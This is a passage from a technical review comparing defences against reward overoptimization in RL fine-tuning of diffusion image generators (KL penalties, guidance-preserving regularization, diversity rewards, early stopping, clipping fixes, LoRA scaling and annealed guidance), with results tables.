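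Voters' preferences only partly support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that DDRL alone raises rewards in a way voters like. In seven of the eight settings, DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by less than the untuned model did, which suggests that it also improved the videos. Ye and colleagues had limited these runs to 128 iterations to reduce hacking in the rival methods. The difference was much clearer after 256 iterations. Voters then preferred DDRL's videos in 32% of comparisons with the untuned model, and the untuned model's in 16%. For the three rival runs, they preferred the tuned videos in 4% to 8% of comparisons and the untuned ones in 32% to 84%.

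DDRL also worked on images. Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on OCR, using pictures from the pretrained model as data. DDRL reached an OCR reward of 0.82, against 0.85 for *Flow-GRPO*, and voters preferred its pictures by 22 points. Its ImageReward was 1.14, compared with 1.13 for the pretrained model and 1.03 for *Flow-GRPO*. The OCR rewards are close enough to make the comparison informative, but both are well below the 0.96 that other methods have reached, and the damage from OCR training usually grows with the reward.

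DDRL doesn't need to keep a reference model in memory. Its standard version evaluates the pretraining loss at every step of each generated sample, which doubles the number of network evaluations in training. Another version evaluates the loss only once per sample. After 256 iterations, this version had a slightly higher reward than the standard one on text prompts (0.636 against 0.627), but a lower reward when the prompt included an image (0.143 against 0.180).

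### Preserving the effect of guidance

In *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose protecting the correction that guidance makes to each of the pretrained model's predictions, instead of the model's whole behaviour. Reward training also changes the predictions, and they measure how far the two changes point in the same direction.

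After training on GenEval, the angle between the learned change and the guidance direction averaged about 93.5 degrees, so the learned change did nothing to reproduce the effect of guidance. Rotating it towards the guidance direction at each denoising step, without changing its length, gave clearer pictures that matched the prompt better, while rotating it further away quickly ruined them. However, the original angle had the highest GenEval reward, so reward training does not push the model towards this correction.

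Their method, Conditional Contrast Regularization (CCR), adds the correction during training:

1. Predict the clean image from the tuned model's current noisy image.
2. Add fresh noise to that prediction.
3. Run the frozen pretrained model on the result, once with the prompt and once without.
4. Scale the difference between its two predictions to a standard size, and move the tuned model's prediction in that direction.

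The scaling in the last step keeps the push the same size wherever the tuned model is. A KL penalty vanishes when the two models agree, but CCR keeps pushing towards a more guided look, so it is closer to a second training goal than to a limit on drift.

Zheng and colleagues compared CCR with other defences on Z-Image, a newer image generator, using a DiffusionNFT-style algorithm. DeQA rates low-level image quality.

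| Method | GenEval reward | DeQA after GenEval training | PickScore reward | DeQA after PickScore training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with guidance | 0.667 | 3.92 | 0.770 | 3.92 |
| Small KL penalty | 0.938 | 3.24 | 0.842 | 3.71 |
| KL penalty 100 times larger | 0.952 | 3.17 | 0.830 | 3.47 |
| DDRL | 0.923 | 3.64 | 0.814 | 3.77 |
| GARDO | 0.758 | 3.36 | 0.749 | 2.47 |
| CCR | 0.960 | 4.33 | 0.830 | 4.35 |

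CCR produced by far the best image quality, at a reward equal or close to the best. A larger KL penalty did not help, which fits the problem with unguided references that Zhu and colleagues identified. Guidance alone does not explain CCR's result, because CCR also did better than a run that used ordinary guidance in both training and generation.

GARDO's result is hard to reconcile with the 0.95 on GenEval that He and colleagues reported, also with DiffusionNFT. After PickScore training, GARDO scored below the guided pretrained model. The base model is different, and a method with this many settings may need retuning for each base model. Its published settings do not seem to transfer reliably. DDRL did better, although its data here came from another generator, Qwen-Image-2.

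The comparison also relies on automatic scores, without human votes or a diversity measure, although guidance is known to make images less varied. One of its clarity measures, the variance of an edge filter's output, also rises with noise and oversharpening. In one setting CCR scored 2,063 on this measure, compared with 1,279 for the guided pretrained model. CCR's benefit also depends on the base model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which most of the other studies use, ordinary training kept some of the guidance direction by itself, so CCR had less to add.

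### Rewarding images for keeping the set varied

The remaining fault is that a KL penalty acts on denoising paths. Passaro and colleagues add a term that depends only on finished images, an approach they call distributional functional rewards. Their main version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of images.

Let ρ(x, y) = ‖x − y‖ᵇ be a distance between two latents, with b between 0 and 2. If x and x′ come from the tuned model and y and y′ from the reference model, then

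MMD² = E[ρ(x, y)] − ½ E[ρ(x, x′)] − ½ E[ρ(y, y′)]

This is the average distance between the two sets minus half the average distance within each. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

The MMD describes a whole set, but a policy gradient needs a reward for each image. To get one, suppose the tuned model shifts a tiny share of its probability, η, to a particular image x. Apart from constants that are the same for every x, the first term rises by η · E[ρ(x, y)]. The expression ½ E[ρ(x, x′)] rises by η · E[ρ(x, x′)], without the ½ because x can be either member of the pair. The last term stays the same. An image should earn a reward for reducing the MMD, so

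r_MMD(x) = E[ρ(x, x′)] − E[ρ(x, y)]

The first term pushes the tuned model's images apart, which works against collapse. The second pulls them toward the reference model's images, which limits drift.

A made-up example with b = 1 shows how the two terms interact. Each image is a single number, and the reference model makes images at 0 and at 10 equally often. An image at 30 is an exploit that the reference model never makes.

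| Tuned model's images | Reward at 0 | Reward at 10 | Reward at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at 0, 10% at 10 | −4 | +4 | +4 |
| 50% at 0, 50% at 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45% at 0, 45% at 10, 10% at 30 | +2.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 |

In the first row, the model is collapsing onto 0, and the reward is higher for the neglected images at 10. But it is just as high for an exploit at 30, which is also far from most samples. The reward discourages exploits only when they become common, as in the last row. A KL penalty, by contrast, is largest for images that the reference model never makes. The two terms therefore complement each other, and Passaro and colleagues keep the velocity anchor alongside the new reward.

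The method estimates the repelling term from the group of images already generated during training, and the attracting term from eight reference images per prompt. It then subtracts the group's average, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and adds it to each image's advantage. No gradient passes through the distance, so the method also works with rewards such as OCR.

The same derivation gives a reward for any suitable measure of a set. One version uses the Fréchet distance. Another uses DreamSim diversity and only pushes images apart, with a reward of −z(x) · E[z(x′)], where z is the scaled feature vector. Passaro and colleagues point out that DRIFT already uses an equivalent bonus. DiverseGRPO, another earlier method, clusters a group's images by content and bases each image's bonus on the size of its cluster.

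They tested all three versions on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with RAM as the training algorithm and the matched-reward protocol described earlier. The table compares them with the strongest KL penalty that reached the same reward on every seed. Time is relative to that KL-only run.

| Reward reached | Added reward | β | Time | Fréchet distance | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR 0.96 | None | 5 | 1.00 | 137 | 0.192 |
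| OCR 0.96 | MMD | 4 | 1.22 | 125 | 0.197 |
| OCR 0.96 | Fréchet | 4 | 1.32 | 121 | 0.213 |
| OCR 0.96 | DreamSim | 5 | 1.01 | 136 | 0.224 |
| GenEval 0.95 | None | 3 | 1.00 | 113 | 0.184 |
| GenEval 0.95 | MMD | 2 | 1.07 | 111 | 0.200 |
| GenEval 0.95 | Fréchet | 2 | 1.23 | 111 | 0.199 |
| GenEval 0.95 | DreamSim | 2 | 1.09 | 115 | 0.218 |

The DreamSim reward raised diversity the most and hardly affected drift, as expected from a term that only pushes samples apart. On OCR, the MMD reward reduced drift by more than the variation between seeds, but its gain in diversity was within that variation. On GenEval the pattern reversed, with a tie on drift and a narrow gain in diversity. The Fréchet version's low drift may be partly due to training on features similar to those used to measure drift. The MMD version uses no vision network, so its results are less open to this bias.

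The advantage was larger at a GenEval reward of 0.96. Only one KL setting, β = 2, reached that reward reliably, with a Fréchet distance of 120 and a diversity of 0.174. All three versions with an added reward also reached it. The MMD version had a Fréchet distance of 111 and a diversity of 0.196, and the DreamSim version raised diversity to 0.225. A larger β did not reach 0.96, so the KL penalty alone could not produce these gains.

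Much of the diversity loss remains. At a GenEval reward of 0.95, the most varied model had a diversity of 0.218, compared with 0.302 for the pretrained model. On OCR, the most varied model had 0.224 and the pretrained model had 0.258.

Each training step took 3% to 9% longer with an added reward. Total time rose more in some cases because the attracting term also slows learning. On OCR, the MMD version took 22% longer than the KL-only run, even with a smaller β. The new weight λ interacts with β, so users have to tune the two together.

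Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that attraction to the pretrained model preserves its biases along with its diversity. This could happen with the prompt "Four roses", for which Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces many pictures of whiskey. As reward training replaced these with flowers, the remaining whiskey pictures would differ from the tuned model's other images but resemble many of the reference model's. The MMD reward would then give a bonus to the pictures that training was meant to remove. The DreamSim reward has no attracting term, but it would still favour a whiskey picture among flowers because it is different.

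## Early stopping and limits on update size

Early stopping limits drift by ending training, or by returning to a checkpoint saved before the images got worse, whereas a KL penalty discourages drift while training continues. If each update moves the model by at most a distance s, then n updates move it by at most n · s. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that in language models trained without a penalty, the KL divergence from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so steady movement in one direction would produce this pattern. Halving the number of steps would then cut the divergence to about a quarter.

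Early stopping requires no reference model and saves compute, but it gives up the reward that longer training would have brought. It also applies to the whole generator, so training cannot stop for one prompt and continue for another.

### Choosing when to stop

The proxy reward keeps rising during overoptimization, so it gives no sign of when to stop. Gao and colleagues could find the right moment because they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts, optimized a language model against a proxy, and tracked both scores. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

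R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at ln d = a/b − 1. It is back at its starting level when d is e times as large, which means about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The curve is fairly flat near its peak. Stopping at half the best KL divergence loses about 5% of the possible gain, and stopping at twice the best value loses about 8%. If image generators follow a similar curve, the stopping point does not have to be exact.

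Ordinary training runs have no gold score to show when to stop, so experimenters can instead end training when the KL divergence reaches a chosen limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this as an implicit form of KL regularization. Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so a limit found on a small model might carry over to a larger one. It would not carry over between algorithms, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than generating n answers and keeping the best. In image generators, the divergence between denoising paths can also grow while the images stay the same. Measuring the distance between sets of finished images avoids that problem, but every check requires many new images.

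Another option is to decide when to stop by looking at the images, since a person can notice flaws that no reward measures. Black and colleagues did this to pick the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate, and took their example images from it. Examples chosen this way don't show how quickly each model would deteriorate with further training.

A held-out reward automates the decision of when to stop. Black and colleagues' 2023 comparison of DDPO with DPOK is an early example of what such a reward can detect. It used the four-prompt ImageReward run described earlier, which had no KL penalty. After 20,000 reward queries, DDPO scored higher than DPOK in every comparison, and its images still looked good. But by 25,000 queries, or about 100 rounds of 256 images, the held-out aesthetic score on the wolf prompt was falling. Black and colleagues judged this overoptimization to be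 neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

DDPO's lead over DPOK is weak evidence against KL penalties. Black and colleagues used their own training settings and trained one model on all four prompts, while DPOK used a separate model for each. They also took DPOK's scores from its paper, which reports them at only one point in training, so the comparison cannot show which method would have degraded less in a longer run.

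Held-out rewards can also fail to detect the damage at all. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports a *Flow-GRPO* run that trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore. All three held-out scores rose, but different seeds gave nearly identical faces, and bodies had distorted proportions. A stopping rule based on those scores would have let the run continue.

### Stopping by the proxy itself

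Some researchers still use the proxy reward to choose a checkpoint. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, count how many of the tuned model's images score higher than the pretrained model's under the training reward. They keep the earliest checkpoint at which this count reaches its maximum.

Suppose 70 of 100 images win at epoch 100, 92 at epoch 200, 92 at epoch 300 and 90 at epoch 400. The rule selects epoch 200, even if the average reward keeps rising until epoch 400. It uses only the number of wins, so raising the scores of images that already win doesn't affect the choice.

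But an image that wins by exploiting the reward model counts as much as any other. The rule therefore assumes that when the reward model scores an image from the tuned model higher than one from the pretrained model, people would prefer it too. That assumption would fail badly with the OCR reward, where correct text on grey static scores higher than a realistic sign with one wrong letter. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rule depends on the reward model, and note that a better-aligned reward improves both the training signal and the choice of checkpoint. A poor reward is therefore at a disadvantage in both training and checkpoint selection when they compare rewards.

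### Is a KL penalty just early stopping?

Black and colleagues chose checkpoints by hand partly because of a finding by Gao and colleagues, who trained a language model with several strengths of KL penalty. At any given KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score was the same at every penalty strength, although penalized models had a higher proxy reward. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, an effect that Gao and colleagues call "akin to early stopping". They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that the higher proxy reward implies the penalized model has learned different behaviour, even if its gold score is the same.

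For images, Liu and colleagues rejected the equivalence, as mentioned earlier, because their penalized models made much better images at almost the same reward.

Both findings can be true, because Gao and colleagues compare models at the same KL divergence and Liu and colleagues compare them at nearly the same proxy reward. If a penalized model has a higher proxy reward than an unpenalized one at a given divergence, it reaches a given proxy reward with less divergence. When both models are past the peak of the gold score, the one with less divergence has the higher gold score, which fits what Liu and colleagues found.

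The unpenalized language model could have had the same gold score with a lower proxy reward if training had stopped sooner. The lower proxy reward doesn't matter if the gold score represents everything people want, but with GenEval, stopping sooner leaves more pictures with the wrong objects.

In the matched-reward comparison described earlier, Passaro and colleagues' RAM runs with stronger penalties had drifted much less at the same OCR reward, so the penalty did more than stop training early. Its benefit for diversity is less clear. On GenEval, diversity at matched reward hardly depended on β, so a stronger penalty preserved little more diversity than stopping at that reward would have.

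*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Liu and colleagues. It reports that a KL penalty mainly changes how long training takes, and that runs with and without it show similar hacking once they reach comparable rewards. This finding is a judgement about the kind of hacking seen in the images, and it may depend on the strength of the penalty. In the RAM runs on OCR, ImageReward fell sharply under the weakest penalty but not under stronger ones. *Explicit Critic Guidance* also recommends early stopping when training on several rewards at once, because shortcuts can still take over if training continues long enough.

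*iADD* (2026) compares models' diversity at a fixed reward and their reward at a fixed diversity. A DPOK-style penalty made training more robust to reward hacking, but *iADD*'s own training method gave better results without a penalty. A different training method, as well as a KL penalty, can therefore improve on the trade-off between reward and diversity that early stopping offers.

### Why clipping does not limit total drift

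Early stopping limits the number of updates, and clipping limits the size of each one by removing the incentive, within a round of training, to move the probability ratio ρₜ outside a narrow band around 1.

The next round generates new images with the updated weights, and the limit applies to movement from those weights, so clipping never measures the distance from the pretrained model. Black and colleagues used a band of δ = 0.0001, much narrower than is usual in reinforcement learning. With 50 denoising steps, this lets the probability of a whole path rise by about 0.5% per round. If every round pushes in the same direction, 1,000 rounds can make the path about 150 times as likely. Even the limit for a single round is loose, since updates made for other images can move a step's probability outside the band.

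In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), the KL penalty discourages reward hacking and the loss of pretrained abilities, while a limit on each update controls the mismatch between the current weights and those that generated the images.

Limiting each update can still slow the total drift. Gao and colleagues trained with PPO, the algorithm DDPO takes its clipping from. PPO implicitly penalizes moving away from a recent version of the model, which also slows movement away from the initial model. This indirect effect appeared to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues do not know why.

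### Repairing the clip in flow models

Wang and colleagues found that clipping in *Flow-GRPO* restrained only one side of the updates. The sampler draws each step as μ_old + s · z, where z is standard Gaussian noise and s = σₜ√h is the width of the step. With Δ = μ_old − μ_θ, subtracting the two Gaussian log-probabilities gives

ln ρₜ = −‖Δ‖² / 2s² − (Δ · z) / s

The second term averages to zero and the first is never positive, so the log ratio is negative on average. An exact ratio would still average 1, because a few large values would balance the many small ones. Wang and colleagues measured an average below 1, with ratios typically within 0.001 of 1. The average is probably below 1 because the training code averages log-probabilities over all the numbers in the latent, which removes the large values.

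This shift matters because clipping restrains the reinforcement of good images only at the upper limit and the suppression of bad images only at the lower one. If the log ratios average −0.0002 with a standard deviation of 0.0001, and the limits are at ±0.0001, a ratio must be three standard deviations above average to reach the upper limit, while about 84% of ratios are already below the lower one. In the actual *Flow-GRPO* run, no ratios exceeded the upper limit at any denoising step, so clipping never restrained the reinforcement of good images. Many ratios fell below the lower limit, but only at the final step.

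GRPO-Guard replaces the log ratio with

s · ( ln ρₜ + ‖Δ‖² / 2s² ) = −Δ · z

The added term removes the negative average. Multiplying by s removes a factor that made the spread differ between denoising steps, so one clipping band can work for all of them. GRPO-Guard also divides each step's loss by its step size h. In *Flow-GRPO*, the largest gradients were about 20 times the smallest, which let a few noise levels dominate training. With GRPO-Guard, the largest were about 2.5 times the smallest.

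The table compares ordinary and repaired clipping in runs without a KL penalty. The held-out score is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward (another learned preference model), scaled so that each pretrained generator scores 1. FLUX.1-dev is another flow-matching generator, and its runs use DanceGRPO instead of *Flow-GRPO*.

| Base model | Training reward and steps | Reward, ordinary clipping | Reward, repaired clipping | Held-out score, ordinary | Held-out score, repaired |
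|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval, 1,860 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | OCR, 480 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore, 1,020 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval, 1,260 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev | OCR, 540 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The rewards in each row are nearly equal after the same number of steps, so slower training cannot explain the better held-out scores. Wang and colleagues also used a lower learning rate with GRPO-Guard, which may account for part of the gain. In a separate test on OCR, correcting the average of the log ratio alone significantly reduced the decline in image quality. People who compared 100 pairs of images for each of GenEval and OCR clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's image quality.

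On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, repaired clipping prevented almost all of the damage from OCR training but only about a third of the damage from GenEval training. After GenEval training, ImageReward was 0.87 with repaired clipping and 0.85 with ordinary clipping, compared with 1.06 for the pretrained model. Liu and colleagues' KL-penalized GenEval model scored higher on ImageReward than its pretrained model, though on different prompts. A KL penalty may therefore protect images better during GenEval training, but it makes training longer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repaired clipping cannot eliminate reward hacking caused by errors in the reward model.

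### Overoptimization or instability

A training run can fail without overoptimizing its reward. Anil and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 with DDPO on 1,600 varied prompts, using a reward for how well each image matches its prompt. In runs with a clipping band of 0.1 to 0.2, the reward rose briefly and then collapsed after about 150 steps. This was not overoptimization, because the proxy reward itself fell.

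Anil and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates from such varied prompts and to many ratios reaching the clipping limit, which left little useful gradient. The clipping band may also have contributed, since it was at least 1,000 times as wide as the one Black and colleagues used. With Black and colleagues' settings, including the narrower band, the DDPO model still finished at 65.7 out of 100, slightly below the pretrained model's 66.9.

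Adding a KL penalty stopped the collapse, but the reward still rose only slightly. A larger coefficient kept the model close to its starting point, and a smaller one did not control the noise well enough. Training was smoothest when Anil and colleagues also compared each reward with a running average for its prompt, though the reward gain remained modest. The penalty stabilized training in these runs, so the results provide no evidence that it prevents reward hacking.

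The distinction between instability and overoptimization also determines which stopping signal will work. The proxy reward falls when training becomes unstable, so it is enough to identify the best checkpoint in that case. But if the model is overoptimizing, the proxy reward keeps rising as the samples get worse, and choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would select one of the most damaged.

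## Interpolating LoRA weights and mixing the base model back in

Early stopping keeps a model from partway through training, while LoRA scaling weakens the finished one by applying only part of the learned weight change:

θ = θ_base + α′ · θ_LoRA

Here θ_base stands for the pretrained weights, θ_LoRA for the learned change and α′ for the LoRA scale. A user can choose α′ after training by generating images from the same prompts at several scales and keeping the scale that gives the best images. This requires no retraining. Mixing the weights doesn't slow generation, because the result is still a single set of weights.

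Clark and colleagues proposed this defence after their reward-gradient method, DRaFT, overfitted to HPSv2 and PickScore, which made the images less varied and less photorealistic. As they lowered the LoRA scale α′, the images changed smoothly from the tuned style back to that of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They suggest that users could adjust this scale much as they adjust the guidance weight. They trained their largest model on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, and generated its published samples at α′ = 0.75. They also added the weight changes from separate PickScore and HPSv2 runs, which produced images that blended the two styles.

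Clark and colleagues compared LoRA scaling, early stopping and a KL penalty by training on HPSv2 and using PickScore as the held-out reward. LoRA scaling worked best. It and early stopping each need only one training run, while a KL penalty needs a separate run for each coefficient. The result is weak evidence against KL penalties in general, because this penalty compared the fine-tuned and base models only at the last denoising step. The test also didn't measure diversity, and PickScore may share some of HPSv2's errors.

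### Why scaling resembles a penalty on the weights

Jena and colleagues prove that LoRA scaling can give the same model as training with a penalty on weight changes. Let f(θ) be the negative of the expected reward, so that training minimizes it, and suppose that training has reached a minimum at θ* = θ_base + θ_LoRA. The slope is zero there. If f is also locally convex, it looks like a bowl near the minimum:

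f(θ) ≈ f(θ*) + (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

The matrix H describes how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. Now add a penalty with the same shape, centred on the pretrained weights:

α · (θ − θ_base)ᵀ H (θ − θ_base)

Here α is the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with LoRA's training constant. At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so

H(θ − θ*) + α · H(θ − θ_base) = 0

θ = (θ* + α · θ_base) / (1 + α) = θ_base + θ_LoRA / (1 + α)

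This is the LoRA formula with α′ = 1/(1 + α). The scale α′ is 1 without a penalty and approaches 0 as the penalty gets stronger.

The quadratic bowl also predicts how much reward the model loses when its LoRA update is scaled down. At scale α′, the model has moved a fraction α′ of the distance from the pretrained weights to the minimum. The lost reward is proportional to the square of the remaining distance, so the model keeps a fraction 1 − (1 − α′)² of the reward gain.

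| LoRA scale α′ | Equivalent penalty α | Share of reward gain kept | Squared size of weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 99% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 91% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 51% | 9% |

At α′ = 0.7, the model keeps 91% of the reward gain. If drift grows with the square of the weight change, as KL divergence does for small changes, then drift falls by about half.

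This approximation may not fit real training runs, which often stop while the reward is still rising, so the slope at the end is not zero. If the reward rose in a straight line between the two models, a scale of 0.7 would keep only 70% of the gain. The approximation also holds only near θ*, and the pretrained weights may lie well outside that region. For example, if a model's lettering became legible only after most of the learned change was applied, a scale of 0.7 could lose nearly all of the gain.

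The proof also doesn't quite establish the lemma as written. The lemma is stated for an ordinary L2 penalty, which treats all weights alike, but the proof uses one weighted by H. An ordinary penalty of strength 1 would keep 80% of the change in a direction where H is 4 but only 50% where H is 1, so it would not scale every weight by the same factor.

Weighting by H also means that this penalty counts a weight change only to the extent that it affects the proxy reward. A change that blurred the background without affecting the OCR score would add nothing to the penalty. Scaling would still shrink that change with all the others, but the proof gives no reason to expect better images. A KL penalty would count the blur because it measures changes in the network's predictions.

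### Early steps set the composition

Jena and colleagues raise two objections to both LoRA scaling and KL penalties. One is that these defences act on all denoising steps alike, although different steps affect the picture differently. Suppose a generator can make only two pictures, represented by the numbers 1 and −1. Under the noising formula for diffusion models, when ᾱₜ = 0.01 the pictures are scaled to 0.1 and −0.1, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.995. A noisy sample at that point could still become either picture. When ᾱₜ = 0.9, the pictures are at 0.95 and −0.95 and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so which picture the sampler will produce is largely settled.

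Early steps therefore determine the kind of picture, and late steps add detail. A defence meant to preserve variety should keep the fine-tuned model close to the base model mainly in the early steps. Language models have no such division, because every word they generate is part of the answer.

The other objection is that both defences pull the model towards the pretrained style, even when the reward was meant to change that style. Jena and colleagues call this reference mismatch. If PickScore training has given a model richer textures, lowering the LoRA scale restores varied compositions but also brings back some of the plainer textures.

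This second objection is strongest for rewards that measure style. With OCR and GenEval, the damage described earlier was mostly static, blur and ripples, which are faults of detail, so a pull towards the pretrained model in the late steps may prevent them.

Clark and colleagues had already tried using the tuned weights for only part of the 50-step sampling process. When they used them for only the last steps, the images hardly changed unless the tuned weights ran for at least 10 to 20 steps. Using them for only the first steps showed that those steps mattered too, so leaving the early steps to the pretrained model loses some of the effect of reward training.

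### Annealed Importance Guidance

Jena and colleagues propose a method that lets the pretrained model control the early steps and the tuned model the late ones. They call it Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), after a statistical technique that moves samples gradually from an easy distribution to a difficult one. At each step the sampler runs both networks and mixes their predictions:

ε_AIG(xₜ, t) = γ(t) · ε_base(xₜ, t) + (1 − γ(t)) · ε_tuned(xₜ, t)

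γ(t) = 1 − ((T − t)/T)ᵖ

The pretrained model's weight γ starts at 1, when the image is pure noise, and ends at 0. With p = 2, γ is still 0.75 halfway through sampling and 0.44 three quarters of the way through. With p = 5, it is 0.97 at the halfway point.

Like the LoRA scale, p can be chosen after training. But each step needs predictions from two models, which roughly doubles the time to generate an image. Memory use need not increase much, because one network can make both predictions, one with its LoRA weights switched on and one with them off.

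AIG works only if every composition the pretrained model starts has a high-reward version nearby. Jena and colleagues think this is usually true of style but not of counts or spatial relationships. If the early steps lay out two giraffes for a prompt specifying three, the late steps can improve their fur but are unlikely to add a third.

### KL penalties, LoRA scaling and AIG compared

Jena and colleagues tested all three defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL, training each model separately on PickScore and HPSv2. They tried eight coefficients for the KL penalty (0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50). Each run took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours, so testing every coefficient on both models with both rewards comes to 1,024 GPU-hours. LoRA scaling and AIG needed only the four runs without a penalty, or 128 GPU-hours.

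The best KL coefficient differed between models. Stable Diffusion XL made high-quality images at β = 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best on PickScore at β = 0.1. Unstable training would explain the breakdown better than overoptimization, which is unlikely because a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to its pretrained behaviour.

For the main comparison, they plotted reward against diversity at every setting of each defence. They measured reward on more than 1,600 varied prompts and on the HPSv2 test prompts. To measure diversity, they generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts and compared them with the pretrained model's images using Fréchet distance, recall and spectral distance.

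After PickScore training, AIG kept more diversity at a given reward than LoRA scaling or the KL penalty, on both models and all three measures. LoRA scaling generally came second. It was competitive on the Fréchet distance but had lower recall and a larger spectral distance, especially on Stable Diffusion XL. After HPSv2 training, AIG's lead was smaller and the KL penalty did better than LoRA scaling, so the results don't support a general ranking of those two.

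The KL penalty may also have been at a disadvantage. Jena and colleagues trained with DRaFT-1, which passes the reward gradient through only the last denoising step, and they computed the penalty's gradient through that step alone. The penalty therefore acted directly on the step that sets the finest detail, and affected composition only because all steps share the same weights. A penalty on the early steps might have preserved more variety.

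These comparisons used the training reward, so a better trade-off does not establish that the pictures were better. CLIP scores offer a partial check on whether the images matched their prompts. Tuned models without a defence scored below the pretrained models. AIG scored higher than LoRA scaling on the varied prompts and on three of the four HPSv2 categories. The exception was photographs, where AIG kept more of the cartoon-like look that reward training had introduced.

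In a user study, 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes. For each vote, they compared two sets of nine images for the same prompt, one from AIG with p = 2 and one from the tuned model without any defence. The table gives the share of votes for each, with AIG first, and the remaining votes were ties.

| Model and training reward | More varied | Better quality | Better match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
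| Stable Diffusion 1.4, HPSv2 | 77% / 3% | 49% / 16% | 21% / 14% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, PickScore | 77% / 7% | 32% / 23% | 23% / 17% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, HPSv2 | 80% / 7% | 57% / 24% | 18% / 19% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, PickScore | 87% / 3% | 58% / 18% | 35% / 10% |

People noticed the gain in variety when looking at just nine images, and perceived quality did not fall. However, AIG is the researchers' own method, and they compared it only with an undefended DRaFT model. They did not test whether people would also prefer AIG to the same model at a LoRA scale of 0.75, which generates images in about half the time.

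### Switching from one model to the other

Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025), in *ImageReFL*, use a simpler form of the same idea, which they call combined generation. The pretrained model runs alone until step T′, and the tuned model does the rest:

ε(xₜ, t) = ε_base(xₜ, t) if t > T′, and ε_tuned(xₜ, t) if t ≤ T′

This is AIG with a γ that jumps from 1 to 0, a schedule that Jena and colleagues had suggested but left for future work. Only one of the two models runs at each step, so mixing them does not double the generation time. The drawback is higher memory use, because Sorokin and colleagues keep two full sets of weights available.

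They first applied combined generation to models trained with ReFL, the reward-gradient method that stops the sampler at a random late step. Quality stayed high only if the tuned model ran for many steps, about 30 of 40 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They suspect that, because the tuned model generates whole images during ReFL training, it learns to make many of its changes early. Their new training method, ImageReFL, gives it less opportunity to do so:

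1. Take a real photograph with a caption and add noise up to an intermediate step.
2. Let the model remove the noise, and score the result with the reward model.
3. Update the weights with the reward gradient through the final step, together with the ordinary pretraining loss.
4. After every three such updates, make one standard ReFL update on a fully generated image.

The model learns to improve an existing composition, so at generation time it needs only the last 10 of 40 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the last 5 on Stable Diffusion XL.

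Sorokin and colleagues also independently tested AIG on their ReFL models. The table covers training on HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2. Diversity is an average cosine distance (higher is better), and FID is measured here against real photographs (lower is better).

| Model | Method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL | 37.80 | 22.07 | 1.16 | 0.172 | 48.4 |
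| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL with AIG | 36.07 | 21.89 | 1.02 | 0.231 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL, combined generation | 36.83 | 22.00 | 1.07 | 0.220 | 39.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 22.05 | 1.18 | 0.220 | 39.9 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | ReFL | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.48 | 0.153 | 45.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | ReFL with AIG | 37.48 | 23.00 | 1.30 | 0.233 | 42.2 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | ReFL, combined generation | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.45 | 0.232 | 29.0 |
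| Stable Diffusion XL | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.52 | 0.212 | 31.7 |

AIG preserved diversity here too, but it lowered ImageReward more than combined generation did. On Stable Diffusion XL, the two methods had almost the same diversity, and combined generation scored higher on both held-out rewards. ImageReFL had the best held-out scores on that model but slightly less diversity.

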